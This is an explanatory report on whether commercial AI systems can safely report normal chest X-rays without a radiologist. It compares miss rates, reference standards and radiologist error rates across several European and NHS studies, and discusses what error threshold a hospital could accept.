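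A CT scan on the same day does not fully settle such arguments, because its cross-sectional images also show things that no one could see on the X-ray. Basar, Seker and colleagues (2026), in *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, warn that counting all of these as misses would make an AI look worse at reading X-rays than it is. They used CT to confirm that an abnormality existed, but counted it only if radiologists could also find it on the X-ray, which excluded nodules under 6 mm, for example. This is a fairer test of the software, but it still depends on radiologists' judgement, which CT was meant to replace.

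Using CT also changes who is in the study, because doctors order CT scans for patients they are worried about. Of the 940 patients in this study, 441 had at least one of the seven abnormalities the AI looked for. The X-ray and CT scan were not always taken on the same day. The researchers accepted a gap of up to two days for conditions that change quickly and 14 days for the rest.

### A normal image is not always a reassuring answer

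The smoker with a cough and weight loss in Nash and colleagues' example may have a completely clear X-ray. An AI that calls it normal is right under every definition except "no change", which would need an earlier image. But the doctor asked for the X-ray because of a concern about cancer, which a clear X-ray doesn't rule out. According to the NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays*, X-rays detect only four in five lung cancers. In the LungIMPACT trial, patients with lung cancer waited a median of 177 days for their diagnosis when both the radiologist and the AI had called the X-ray normal, and 38 days when both had called it abnormal. Some of the X-rays that both called normal may have shown no visible tumour, in which case they weren't misread.

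A radiologist who reads the request can write that the X-ray is clear and recommend a CT scan because of the weight loss. In Britain, this advice also has legal weight. Software that analyses only the image can't give this advice. The manufacturer could add a standard warning to every normal report, but it would also appear on the report for the 34-year-old with a three-week cough, and referrers would probably stop reading it. It would make more sense to send requests that mention symptoms such as weight loss to a radiologist, whatever the AI's score.

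A referrer can act on the symptoms without advice. ChestLink's one critical miss in the Danish test was the X-ray of a 44-year-old man with chest pain and breathlessness. The original radiologist had also called it normal, but a CT scan five hours later showed pneumonia. Autonomous reporting relies more than ordinary reporting on referrers following up symptoms after a normal result, because the referrer becomes the only person who considers the result together with the patient's history.

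Context also complicates comparisons between AI and radiologists. A radiologist who leaves a healed fracture out of a report may have seen it and decided that it didn't matter. Louis Plesner, who led the Danish studies, thinks radiologists' use of the clinical picture probably explains why the AI's mistakes in the later study were more serious on average than theirs. His group had a radiologist grade each missed finding by what he would have done about it. A miss was insignificant if he would have mentioned the finding but expected no action, significant if he would have expected action, and critical if he would, for instance, have phoned the referring doctor immediately. The grader could see the patient's earlier X-rays but did not know whether the AI or a radiologist had missed the finding.

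### Agreeing on a definition

Nash and colleagues want the profession to agree on a definition of normal, or regulators to set its boundaries, before hospitals use autonomous reporting. They also want manufacturers to disclose the criteria used to develop and test their software. Disclosure is easier and need not wait for a consensus. It would let a hospital see, for instance, whether a product's low miss rate depends on counting enlarged hearts as normal.

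Mansoor and colleagues offer their region-by-region list as a blueprint for testing other products. It is a reasonable starting point, but they wrote it for triage, where a radiologist eventually reads every X-ray, and a list for autonomous reporting might have to be stricter. A list is also little help in resolving disagreements over degree unless it includes measurements. In Duggan and colleagues' study, most of one panel first thought a patient's heart was normal in size, and the dissenting radiologist changed their minds by measuring its width against the width of the chest.

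The wording of the report would have to match the definition of normal. ChestLink's European certificate covers reports of "no abnormality", which is false for a patient with a harmless healed rib fracture. If the profession decides to count X-rays with minor findings as normal, an accurate report would have to say that the X-ray shows nothing that needs action.

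## How often do systems that clear normal chest X-rays miss disease?

In the most informative test so far, about one in every 400 X-rays that the AI called normal showed something that expert reviewers considered clinically significant. Other studies have found rates from zero to about one in 80, but they grade misses differently, and in some of them the AI cleared too few X-rays to measure such a rare event.

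### A year of X-rays at five NHS sites

Storey and colleagues ran their silent trial of Annalise CXR Enterprise for 12 months. Because the trial was silent, the radiologists' reports were an independent check on the AI. The AI called 12,422 of the 63,083 X-rays normal (20%) and the rest abnormal. Measured against the reports, it had a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 35%.

The AI's 97% sensitivity, which sounds too low for software that might report alone, may partly reflect labelling errors. The AI and the reports agreed on "normal" for 18.5% of all X-rays, or about 11,670. The AI called about 750 more X-rays normal although their reports were labelled "abnormal". These labels came from text-reading software, which can make mistakes, for instance when a report mentions a disease only to rule it out. Storey and colleagues excluded 412 labelling errors. If all 412 were among the 750,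 more than half of the apparent misses were not the AI's mistakes, and about 340 real disagreements remained. Expert reviewers found 31 clinically significant misses among the discrepant cases.

| What counts as a miss | Misses | Per study examined | Per cleared study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any disagreement with the labelled report | about 750 | 1.2% | 6% |
| Disagreements left after removing labelling errors | about 340 | 0.5% | 2.7% |
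| Clinically significant misses only | 31 | 0.05% | 0.25% |

The highest figure is more than 100 times the lowest, though all six describe the same software and the same patients. The 0.05% in the abstract is correct, but it is a poor measure of how far to trust a normal result, because a system can lower it just by clearing fewer X-rays. If the AI had cleared only 100 of the 63,083 and missed a tumour in ten of them, its miss rate per study examined would have been under 0.02%. The 0.25% figure doesn't have this problem, but it is based on only 31 cases, so allowing for chance, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.17% to 0.35%.

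In a year across the five sites, the AI missed 31 findings that a radiologist reported, or about one every 12 days. The expert review covered cases where the AI and the radiologist disagreed, so a tumour that both overlooked would have counted as a correct normal. In the LungIMPACT trial, for example, the radiologist and a different AI product both called the X-ray normal in 33 of 558 patients with lung cancer. The 0.25% is therefore a better estimate of the extra misses from removing the radiologist than of all the disease among the cleared X-rays.

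Most of the missed findings were "subtle or overlapping lesions". A chest X-ray shows the depth of the body in one flat image, so the heart, ribs or diaphragm can cover a lesion. The 66-year-old smoker's nodule, half hidden behind his heart, is a typical example. Radiologists also find these lesions hard to see, but in each of the 31 cases the radiologist who reported the X-ray had described the finding.

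### Six earlier studies

Three earlier studies tested ChestLink. Plesner and colleagues used consecutive X-rays taken in January 2020 in emergency departments, wards and outpatient clinics at four Danish hospitals. Half of the patients were 69 or older. ChestLink cleared about 130 X-rays, ten of which (7.7%) were abnormal. The reference radiologists had classed only one of the ten as critical, the faint pneumonia in the 44-year-old man, so the rate of critical misses among cleared X-rays was 0.8%. ChestLink flagged 616 of the 617 X-rays with critical findings. Plesner told RSNA that his group could not find an X-ray on which the software had made "a major mistake". That is a fair description, since the pneumonia was so faint that the original radiologist missed it too, but 130 cleared X-rays are too few to establish a low rate, and the true rate of critical misses could be as high as 4%.

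ChestLink cleared 8.5% of all X-rays, but the Danish researchers put the autonomous reporting rate at 7.8% because they left out the ten it had cleared wrongly. A hospital using the software could not leave these out, because it would not know which ones were wrong.

Keski-Filppula and colleagues studied patients from Finnish primary care, who were probably healthier. Expert review reduced the apparent misses among the 1,701 cleared X-rays from 156 to nine, or 0.5% of cleared X-rays and 0.09% of all X-rays. The researchers had no CT scans or follow-up to confirm the experts' conclusions, and no details of the patients' ages.

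The largest ChestLink study comes from Birmingham. According to AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*, a preview of a 2024 conference talk, the researchers compared ChestLink with clinicians' reports on 82,761 X-rays from inpatients and outpatients. Clinicians had reported 37,048 as normal, and ChestLink cleared 9,821 of these. It also cleared 426 that clinicians had reported as abnormal. The researchers considered 15 of these disagreements clinically significant, which is 0.15% of the cleared X-rays and about 0.02% of the total.

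*AI as a Medical Device for autonomous reporting of chest radiographs*, by Kale, Vadera and colleagues, describes the Birmingham work as a retrospective validation at one large centre. Aditya Kale, who led the work, gave figures for a larger set of X-rays in *Dr. Aditya Kale*, an interview on the website of ChestLink's manufacturer, Oxipit. His team collected nearly 200,000 X-rays from 2018, of which 140,000 were within ChestLink's scope, and the software cleared just under 15,000. Kale put the reduction in workload at 10.5%, but that is a share of the 140,000. The software cleared about 7.5% of all the chest X-rays the hospital took.

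Kale also said that ChestLink and the original reports disagreed in 4% of cases, and that a consultant's review brought this down to 1%. The 1% is well above the 0.15% from the conference. Both figures may be right if the 1% counts every abnormality the consultant confirmed and the 0.15% counts only those that mattered for care, but neither account defines its terms well enough to tell.

Two studies tested the same version of red dot. In the live service at two NHS trusts, Smith and colleagues counted 36 errors among the 930 X-rays it cleared, or 3.9%. They report the rate as 0.77%, which is the share of all 4,654 X-rays. The error rate among cleared X-rays was almost the same at both trusts, with 16 in 403 at Somerset and 20 in 527 at Calderdale and Huddersfield. The hospitals thought many of the 36 would not have counted as abnormal in practice, and under a looser definition of normal only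 22 errors remained (2.4% of cleared X-rays).

The checking radiologists judged none of the 36 clinically significant. But if the true rate of serious misses were 0.25%, a sample of 930 cleared X-rays would contain two or three on average, and about one such sample in ten would contain none. The result therefore does not show that red dot is safer than the software in the Storey trial.

Dyer, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness of an Artificial Intelligence Solution for Diagnosis of Normal Chest X-Rays*, selected 4,060 X-rays from nine NHS hospital sites to cover a wide range of patients and equipment. Two radiologists read each one independently, and a third settled any disagreement. Red dot cleared 751, of which 28 (3.7%) were abnormal. In all 28 cases, one of the first two radiologists had also called the X-ray normal, which is reassuring. But a finding that is hard to see can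 still be a cancer, and the study didn't grade the misses by seriousness.

The Dutch study, *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload*, has the worst figures. It covered two weeks in October 2016 at an academic hospital and a large community hospital. At the cautious threshold, Lunit's software cleared 314 X-rays, four of which had urgent findings (1.3%). At the manufacturer's default threshold, it cleared 753 and missed 28 urgent findings. The default threshold therefore added 24 urgent misses among 439 more cleared X-rays, about one for every 18. Lunit had not designed or certified the product for finding normal X-rays, so the study tests the idea more than it tests a finished system.

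In the table, each pair of miss rates gives the rate per study examined first, then the rate per cleared study.

| Study | Product | Setting | Reference standard | Share cleared | All misses | Serious misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storey and colleagues | Annalise | Five NHS sites | Reports sorted by software, experts reviewed disagreements | 19.7% | 0.5%, 2.7% | 0.05%, 0.25% |
| Plesner and colleagues | ChestLink | Four Danish hospitals | Thoracic radiologists | 8.5% | 0.7%, 7.7% | 0.07%, 0.8% |
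| Keski-Filppula and colleagues | ChestLink | Finnish primary care | Reports sorted by software, two radiologists reviewed disagreements | 17.8% | 1.6%, 9.2% | 0.09%, 0.5% |
| Birmingham, from AuntMinnie | ChestLink | Inpatients and outpatients | Clinicians' reports sorted by software | about 12% | 0.5%, 4.3% | 0.02%, 0.15% |
| Smith and colleagues | red dot | GP requests at two NHS trusts | One radiologist checked each cleared X-ray | 20.0% | 0.8%, 3.9% | none |
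| Dyer and colleagues | red dot | Nine NHS hospital sites | Two radiologists, with a third to settle disagreements | 18.5% | 0.7%, 3.7% | not graded |
| Dutch study | Lunit | Two Dutch hospitals | Three chest radiologists | 18.8% | 3.6%, 19.1% | 0.2%, 1.3% |

"Serious" misses are those labelled "clinically significant" in the three British studies that graded misses, "critical" in Denmark, "potentially significant" in Finland, and "urgent" or "critical" in the Netherlands.

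### What the software missed

Many of the errors would not have harmed anyone. Ten of the 36 at the two NHS trusts were long-standing bone changes such as old rib fractures or an extra rib. Three were azygos lobes, a harmless variation in the shape of the right lung.

Possible infections are more of a concern. Besides the Danish pneumonia, ChestLink cleared four Finnish X-rays with slightly whiter patches of lung that might have been mild bronchopneumonia. Keski-Filppula and colleagues argue that radiologists often disagree about such patches and that doctors base treatment for this illness mainly on the patient's condition. Their argument is reasonable for a patient who is with a doctor, but less so for one who has gone home to wait for the result. The Dutch misses included a small white patch beside the heart. In the study by Dyer and colleagues, red dot missed a faint white patch in the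 lower left lung.

The misses that matter most are possible cancers. One of the four urgent Dutch misses was a mass at the root of the left lung, which a CT scan confirmed. All three radiologists graded it as urgent. The researchers suspect that Lunit's software missed it because the software checks for widening only in the upper mediastinum. An earlier test of red dot, which Keski-Filppula and colleagues cite, had a worse result. Of 584 X-rays that the software cleared with high confidence, four (0.7%) had critical findings: two lung masses, a nodule and an area of consolidation (lung filled with fluid or other material instead of air).

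A developer might fix the missed mass at the lung root by adding that area to the list of things the software looks for and training it on examples. A longer list won't help with the nodule behind the heart if the nodule leaves almost no trace in the image.

The software rarely cleared an X-ray with an obvious emergency. It flagged all 19 critical findings in the Dutch study, a category that includes collapsed lungs, and the Finnish researchers found no missed collapsed lungs or lung masses. This makes sense because large abnormalities push the score well above any cautious threshold. Autonomous reporting therefore poses a greater risk to patients with small, early tumours than to patients who are visibly ill.

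### Why the studies don't combine into one rate

Dividing all the misses by all the cleared X-rays would give a rate that doesn't describe any real hospital, partly because the rate depends on how common disease is. *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device* reports on an NHS trust where only 64 of 522 X-rays were abnormal. The AI caught 62 of them and correctly cleared 346 of the 458 normal ones, so 2 of the 348 X-rays it cleared (0.6%) were abnormal. Its sensitivity was 97%, the same as in the Storey trial, where the uncorrected miss rate among cleared X-rays was 6%. If 47% of the trust's X-rays had been abnormal, as in that trial, about 3.5% of those the software cleared would have been abnormal.

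The studies differ just as much in how they grade misses. Smith and colleagues list seven findings that could point to serious illness, including nodules, masses and a collapsed lung, but consolidation is not on the list. The pneumonia that was the Danish study's one critical miss might therefore not have counted as significant in theirs.

The Finnish researchers excluded rotated, incomplete and poor-quality X-rays, whereas Smith and colleagues included them and counted each one that red dot cleared as an error. This difference added nine misses to red dot's total, which makes it look worse than ChestLink for reasons unrelated to disease.

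In two of the studies, the researchers also chose the threshold after seeing the test results. Smith and colleagues reset red dot's thresholds to clear 20% of the X-rays, and the Dutch researchers picked their cautious threshold using the same X-rays on which they then measured misses. A threshold fitted to one set of patients usually performs a little worse on another.

A hospital buying a product today may also get a version that none of the studies in the table tested. The Danish researchers tested ChestLink 2.6, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports*. Storey and colleagues used version 2.38 of Annalise's product, and Pettit, Ryan and colleagues have since evaluated version 3.8 for use in an NHS trust.

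A simple total would also mostly reflect Birmingham and the Storey trial, which supply about 22,000 of the 26,000 cleared X-rays in the table. They tested different products, but their rates of serious misses per cleared study were similar, at 0.15% and 0.25%. These are probably the best available estimates for a general hospital with a mix of patients, but both leave out anything the original reader also missed.

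### Who did the research

Manufacturers were involved in much of this evidence. Everyone who wrote the two red dot papers worked for behold.ai or held stock in it, and both papers are preprints that journals had not yet reviewed. Oxipit supplied a co-author and the text-reading software for the Finnish study. Two researchers on the Danish study disclosed financial ties to the medical device industry, according to HealthDay's *AI Has High Sensitivity for Abnormal Chest Radiographs*. Three of the five people who evaluated the newer Annalise version were company employees. The Dutch researchers, by contrast, list only hospital affiliations.

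The Dutch study also has the highest rate of serious misses, but this can't be attributed to its independence alone, because its software was not built for the task. Company involvement matters more for choices that readers can check, such as resetting a threshold after the fact or re-reading only the X-rays that count against the software, as happened in the Finnish study.

### Age, sex and hospital

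Software can have a low average miss rate and still do badly for some groups of patients. Dyer and colleagues looked for such groups and found that age made the largest difference to whether a patient got an AI result. The table gives their figures for red dot.

| Age | X-rays | Cleared | Abnormal X-rays among those cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–30 | 278 | 141 (51%) | 2 |
| 30–40 | 369 | 172 (47%) | 7 |
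| 40–50 | 463 | 163 (35%) | 9 |
| 50–60 | 698 | 160 (23%) | 5 |
| 60–70 | 736 | 81 (11%) | 5 |
| Over 70 | 1,503 | 27 (2%) | 0 |

Red dot cleared nearly half the X-rays in the 34-year-old woman's age group, but only one in nine in the smoker's. This gives older patients some protection, because a radiologist would still read most of their X-rays. The reliability of the few normal results they do get is less certain. Red dot had no misses in patients over 70, but this is based on only 27 X-rays, so the true rate could easily be one in ten. Between 60 and 70, five of the 81 cleared X-rays were abnormal (6%), the highest rate in the table, but this group was also very small.

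The software cleared about 429 X-rays of women, of which 18 were abnormal, and about 315 of men, of which 10 were abnormal. This difference could easily be due to chance. The software cleared only 22 of 608 X-rays taken from front to back, and none of the 22 was abnormal.

Miss rates varied more between hospitals. One site in the south-east of England had 13 misses among about 196 cleared X-rays, while a site in the east had none among about 121. Dyer and colleagues report no significant variation between sites. A difference this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance if these were the only two sites, but it is less surprising when the pair is picked from nine. The difference is a reason for a hospital to test the software on its own patients, but it doesn't prove that the software fails in some places.

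With only 28 misses across all these groups, the study could have detected only large differences between them. It also had no data on ethnicity or income, and little from the north of England, Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland. The lack of ethnicity data is a serious gap because, as Nash and colleagues note, some studies of AI have found lower sensitivity in minority ethnic groups. If software reports alone, lower sensitivity would mean that more patients in those groups have disease but receive a normal report. Kale says in his interview that patients in Birmingham and Glasgow may differ enough that software needs separate testing in each city.

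### What happened to the patients

None of these studies shows what happens to patients when no radiologist ever checks the AI's report. In the Storey trial, doctors acted on the radiologist's report, so a patient whose nodule the AI missed could still have a CT scan. The Danish, Finnish, Dutch and Birmingham researchers ran the software on old X-rays that radiologists or other clinicians had already reported. The trusts using red dot did use its results in live care, but a radiologist checked them afterwards, almost always within a day.

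LungIMPACT followed patients to a diagnosis, but it left the usual care pathway unchanged, according to UCLH (2026), the hospital trust that led it. Moscow's clinics may have the patients such a study needs, but no known study has followed them.

One obstacle to a trial is the law, since a British hospital can't currently issue a report without a human signature. Another is the number of patients needed. Suppose radiologists missed something serious in 0.25% of the X-rays that an AI would clear, and the AI did so in 0.5%. A trial would need about 9,400 such X-rays in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If the AI cleared a fifth of all X-rays, the trial would have to include about 94,000 in total, roughly the size of LungIMPACT, and someone would have to re-read or follow up every cleared X-ray to find the misses. A trial would need far more X-rays to show an effect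 on deaths from lung cancer.

Old records can partly answer the question more cheaply. The Birmingham X-rays date from 2018, so the patients' later history is already on file. Kale said his team was modelling, for example, what would have happened to a patient if ChestLink had missed the diagnosis. This still involves guessing how a general practitioner would have acted on a normal report for a patient who kept coughing. Kale thought that going straight to full deployment "might be a step too far" and wanted to run ChestLink in the background first.

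## What error rate is acceptable when no radiologist looks?

In the trial by Storey and colleagues, the AI missed a clinically significant finding in about one of every 400 X-rays it called normal. Whether a hospital could accept that rate depends partly on what its radiologists miss, which is hard to measure.

### How often radiologists miss findings

Published error rates range from 0.1% to nearly 28%. The highest comes from the Danish test of ChestLink, in which Plesner and colleagues also checked the radiologists' original reports against their panel. According to Diagnostic Imaging, those reports had a sensitivity of 72.3% for any abnormality and 93.5% for critical ones, compared with 99.1% and 99.8% for the AI. The radiologists therefore missed about 305 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays and about 40 of the 617 with critical findings.

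The lowest figure comes from Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*. They ran Oxipit software on 25,104 X-rays from a Dutch general hospital and a Dutch cancer centre after radiologists had signed the reports. The software compared the abnormalities it detected in each image with the findings in the report, and flagged 5,289 studies where they differed. A radiologist working for Oxipit reviewed these at about three seconds each and picked out 47 with a missed finding that could have changed the patient's care. The hospitals' radiologists confirmed 35 of them, or 0.1% of the X-rays. The missed findings were 25 nodules, six small collapsed lungs and four areas of consolidation.

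Part of the gap arises because the Danish rates are shares of abnormal X-rays, while the Dutch rate is a share of all X-rays. But the 40 critical misses are still 2.6% of all 1,529 Danish X-rays, nearly 20 times the Dutch rate. The Dutch study was also less able to find misses. Its reviewers saw only images that the software had flagged, while the Danish panel read every image, so the Dutch reviewers could not find a nodule that both the software and the first radiologist had missed. The software also checked for only a few kinds of finding, and the study left out bedside X-rays. For these reasons, the Dutch rate of 0.1% is a minimum.

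A full re-reading can find far more. For *Frequency of Missed Findings on Chest Radiographs (CXRs)* (2022), Kaviani, Kalra and colleagues had two chest radiologists re-read 2,407 X-rays from India and the United States that had been reported as normal. They found missed findings in 342 (14.2%), most often a nodule. The paper gives two totals for clinically important findings, including those of borderline importance: 312 and 273, or about one for every eight or nine X-rays. The AI in this study detected only 69 of 131 missed findings, which suggests that a search relying on software can overlook many.

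| How the researchers counted | Misses | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel read every X-ray, any abnormality (Plesner and colleagues) | about 305 | 1,100 abnormal X-rays | 27.7% |
| Same panel, critical findings only | about 40 | 617 X-rays with critical findings | 6.5% |
| Two radiologists re-read normal studies (Kaviani, Kalra and colleagues) | 342 | 2,407 X-rays reported as normal | 14.2% |
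| Software flagged discrepancies, radiologists confirmed them (Topff and colleagues) | 35 | 25,104 X-rays of all kinds | 0.1% |

Estimates of radiologists' error rates vary with the method used. Topff and colleagues cite disagreement rates of 1% to 3% between radiologists reading an everyday mix of cases, and *An Evolution of Reporting* gives an error rate of about 4% across all types of imaging. The review *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* describes a study in which readers marked a missed finding in 17.8% of their ratings of radiologists' chest X-ray reports. The readers rated the same reports repeatedly, so this figure is not the percentage of patients with a missed finding.

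### When leaving a finding out is not an error

Many of the Danish "misses" were probably deliberate omissions. About 265 of the 305 were among the 483 abnormal X-rays that had no critical finding. Radiologists are unlikely to have overlooked the abnormality in more than half of those 483. More likely, they often saw an extra rib or a worn spine and left it out, because they write reports to answer the referrer's question and need not list everything in the image.

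In a sample of 529 flagged reports from the Dutch study, 94 used broad phrases such as "known extensive disease". The patient's doctor would understand that phrase to cover tumours described in earlier reports, but the software treated anything not named as a possible miss. The hospitals' radiologists also rejected three of the 47 suspected misses because the finding was known and had not changed. The Oxipit radiologist could not see the earlier images.

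Researchers therefore need the earlier images and the reason for the request to count human errors fairly, because these help to show whether an omission mattered. Without them, a comparison such as 72.3% for radiologists against 99.1% for the AI makes the AI look better than it is, because it counts findings that radiologists chose to leave out as errors.

### The Danish search for a threshold

Plesner's group dealt with part of this problem in its later study, *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024), by setting aside minor findings and grading the rest by severity. The study included 1,961 patients with a median age of 72, each with one X-ray taken at one of four Danish hospitals in early January 2020. Two chest radiologists classed 1,231 of the X-rays as remarkable and 730 as unremarkable, meaning normal apart from any minor findings.

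The researchers then measured how many X-rays a commercial AI, used outside its approved purpose, could clear at three levels of sensitivity. The table also uses counts from HCPLive's *AI Tool Can Rule Out Unremarkable Pathology on Chest X-Ray*.

| Sensitivity | Unremarkable X-rays cleared | Remarkable X-rays cleared by mistake | Autonomous reporting rate (all studies) | Miss rate per cleared study |
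|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 179 (24.5%) | 1 | 9.2% | 0.6% |
| 99.0% | 344 (47.1%) | 12 | 18.2% | 3.4% |
| 98.0% | 385 (52.7%) | 24 | 20.9% | 5.9% |

Going from 99.0% to 98.0% is not worthwhile, because it clears 41 more unremarkable X-rays but misses 12 more remarkable ones. Plesner told RSNA that AI could on its own report more than half of all normal X-rays, and more than 20% of all X-rays. Those figures match the bottom row, where about one in 17 of the cleared X-rays were remarkable.

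At 99.0% sensitivity, nine of the 12 abnormal X-rays the AI missed had a single remarkable finding, and none had three or more. Patients with one abnormality, like the smoker with his nodule, are therefore more likely to be wrongly reported as normal than patients with several.

The researchers also asked whether the AI's mistakes were worse than the radiologists'. They set the AI to the same sensitivity as the original reports, 87.2%, so the AI and the radiologists each missed 158 remarkable X-rays.

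| Severity of the missed finding | Missed by the AI | Missed in the reports |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 27 | 14 |
| Clinically significant | 51 | 44 |
| Clinically insignificant | 80 | 100 |

The AI had nearly twice as many critical misses. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance (P = 0.01), but the other two could be. Critical misses included findings for which the grader would have recommended follow-up imaging, not only emergencies.

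The AI made as few critical misses as the radiologists, 14, only at a sensitivity of 95.4%. It missed about 57 X-rays at that sensitivity, so about a quarter of its misses were critical, compared with one in 11 of the radiologists'. Plesner concludes that software that reports X-rays alone has to be more sensitive than a radiologist to avoid lowering the standard of care. The exact thresholds are less certain, because the researchers set and tested them on the same patients and a single radiologist graded the misses.

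### Which errors to compare

The simplest standard is that the AI should miss no more than the average radiologist does, but this is too weak. Most of the systems tested so far would probably pass. The Danish AI matched the radiologists' sensitivity of 87.2% but made nearly twice as many critical misses.

It also leaves out how a hospital would use the software. Radiologists would still read the X-rays the AI didn't clear and would still miss some findings, so the hospital's total would include both the AI's misses and theirs. At the Danish threshold where the AI and the reports each had 14 critical misses, a hospital using both would have the AI's 14 plus any of the radiologists' 14 that the AI had passed on to them. The two look equally safe when counted separately, but the combined total could be anywhere from 14, if they missed the same patients, to 28, if they missed entirely different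 ones.

A better way to compare the AI with a radiologist is to consider only the X-rays that the AI clears, and count the abnormalities a radiologist would have found in them. The AI has called all of these X-rays normal, so it has missed every abnormality among them, and at best it ties with a radiologist who would have missed them all too. A hospital should therefore ask how many extra misses it is prepared to accept.

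At the strictest threshold, the Danish AI matched the radiologist. Its only miss was a faint new rib fracture in a 49-year-old woman, which the radiologist had also missed. At 98.0% sensitivity, the AI cleared the X-ray of a 67-year-old woman with a tumour that looked like a pleural plaque (a usually harmless thickening of the lining of the lung), but the radiologist had reported the finding and referred her for a CT scan.

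All 31 significant misses in the trial by Storey and colleagues were extra misses. They made up 0.05% of all X-rays, while the radiologists in the Dutch study had missed something relevant in at least 0.14%. If both rates applied at one hospital, autonomous reporting would increase relevant misses by about a third at most. This is a rough guide, since the two studies graded misses differently.

### How removing cases affects combined accuracy

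In *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026), Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues work out what happens when software removes cases before a radiologist sees them. The FDA's Office of Women's Health supported the research, but the paper does not represent FDA policy.

In this arrangement, a study counts as abnormal only if both the AI and the radiologist call it abnormal. If the radiologist reads the remaining studies as before, the pair cannot find more disease than the radiologist alone. But there are fewer false alarms, because the AI removes some normal studies that the radiologist would have wrongly flagged.

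When the AI clears studies without a radiologist, the number of extra abnormal studies missed depends on how often the AI and the radiologist would miss the same ones. Suppose the AI catches 99% of abnormal studies and the radiologist catches 90%. Out of 1,000 abnormal studies, the AI wrongly clears 10. If its errors are unrelated to the radiologist's, the radiologist would have caught nine of those 10, so together they find 891 instead of the 900 the radiologist would find by reading every study. If the radiologist would have missed all 10, they still find 900.

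Mastrianni and colleagues prove a general version of this. When both readers must call an X-ray positive, combined accuracy improves if the AI's scores follow the radiologist's more closely for diseased patients and less closely for healthy ones. The reverse holds when a positive result from either reader is enough. An AI that makes different mistakes from a radiologist is therefore more useful as a second reader than for clearing X-rays.

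They tested the theory on mammograms (breast X-rays). One American set had 119 images with cancer and 271 without. The radiologists alone had a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 77%. The last column of the table shows the AI's sensitivity multiplied by the radiologists', which is the result to expect if their errors were unrelated.

| AI sensitivity | AI specificity | Combined sensitivity | Combined specificity | Combined sensitivity if errors were unrelated |
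|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 10% | 76% | 78% | 75% |
| 85% | 50% | 70% | 88% | 65% |
| 72% | 70% | 62% | 93% | 55% |

Overlapping errors reduced the loss at every threshold, but clearing half of the healthy images still lowered sensitivity by more than six percentage points. In a Swedish dataset, the AI was more accurate and its scores followed the radiologist's more closely for women with cancer. Clearing half of the healthy women in that dataset lowered sensitivity by at most 0.2 percentage points in any category of breast density.

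The calculations assume that radiologists don't change how they read. Radiologists who know that the software has already removed the most obviously normal X-rays might flag more of the rest, which could recover some of the lost sensitivity but cause more false alarms. These readers were looking only for breast cancer, whereas a chest X-ray can show many diseases, so the percentages don't carry over to chest X-rays even if the principle does.

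### Weighting by severity

Another standard would weight each miss by the harm it could do. In the Danish comparison, when the AI and the reports each had 158 misses, the AI had 13 more critical misses, seven more significant ones and 20 fewer insignificant ones. It therefore did worse whatever the exact weights are, as long as more serious misses count for more.

The harm a miss would have done is harder to determine. In *Performance of a Chest Radiography AI Algorithm*, Kaviani, Digumarthy and colleagues (2022) looked at reports that radiologists had later corrected, a method they say underestimates the true number of errors. In 34 cases, the correction was for a missed nodule and the patient then had a CT scan. Two of the nodules were malignant, one was benign on biopsy, and the other 31 remained stable. A reviewer could not reliably have identified the two malignant nodules from the X-ray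 alone.

### Almost no critical misses

A hospital could instead require a critical miss rate close to zero among the X-rays the AI clears. Radiologists don't achieve this rate across all their work, but the AI may come close by clearing only the easiest cases. It is difficult to prove that the AI meets this standard because serious misses are rare.

Suppose the software clears 3,000 X-rays and a thorough check finds no serious misses. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of finding none among *n* cleared X-rays is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest rate reasonably consistent with this result, statisticians usually set that chance at 5%:

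(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. For 3,000 cleared X-rays, *p* is 0.1%, so an AI that made no serious misses in that sample could still have a true rate of one in 1,000. If it cleared a fifth of England's 7 million annual chest X-rays, that rate would mean 1,400 serious misses a year.

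Only cleared X-rays count towards *n*. Red dot had no significant misses among 930 cleared X-rays, which is consistent with a true miss rate of up to 0.32%. Ruling out a rate above 0.01% would take 30,000 cleared X-rays without a serious miss, or 150,000 X-rays in total if the AI cleared a fifth of them. If the check found one serious miss among 3,000 cleared X-rays, the upper limit would rise from 0.1% to about 0.16%.

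The rule also holds only if the check finds every miss. If one radiologist does the checking and overlooks faint nodules, a count of zero misses is less reassuring.

A practical standard would set a maximum number of extra serious misses per 1,000 cleared X-rays and require the upper statistical limit of a product's measured rate to stay below it. The result of Storey and colleagues, with an upper limit of about 0.35% (3.5 per 1,000), would meet a maximum of four per 1,000 but not three. Someone has to choose the maximum, because statistics can show only whether a product meets it.

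### Should the standard be stricter for machines?

Radiology staff may accept fewer errors from AI than from people. At a hospital in Copenhagen, new software for grading arthritis in knee X-rays got its first patient wrong. Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023), in *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, then asked staff in the radiology department what error rate they would accept from people and from AI on this task. The 44 people in the analysis, who included secretaries as well as radiologists, accepted an average of 11.3% from people and 6.8% from AI. In an earlier test, the software had made errors in 13% of cases, which is above both limits.

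The survey was small and concerned a condition that isn't life-threatening. The researchers suggest that staff may forgive colleagues more easily because they know them, but that doesn't justify a double standard.

There are better reasons for a stricter standard. Most medical AI is locked, meaning it doesn't learn from its mistakes and always gives the same result for the same image. If it fails to recognise a certain kind of tumour, it may miss that tumour at every hospital that uses it, and again when the patient returns. When radiologists read the X-rays, a different one may read the patient's next image. Autonomous reporting also removes the routine second look, since the referrer may never open an image reported as normal.

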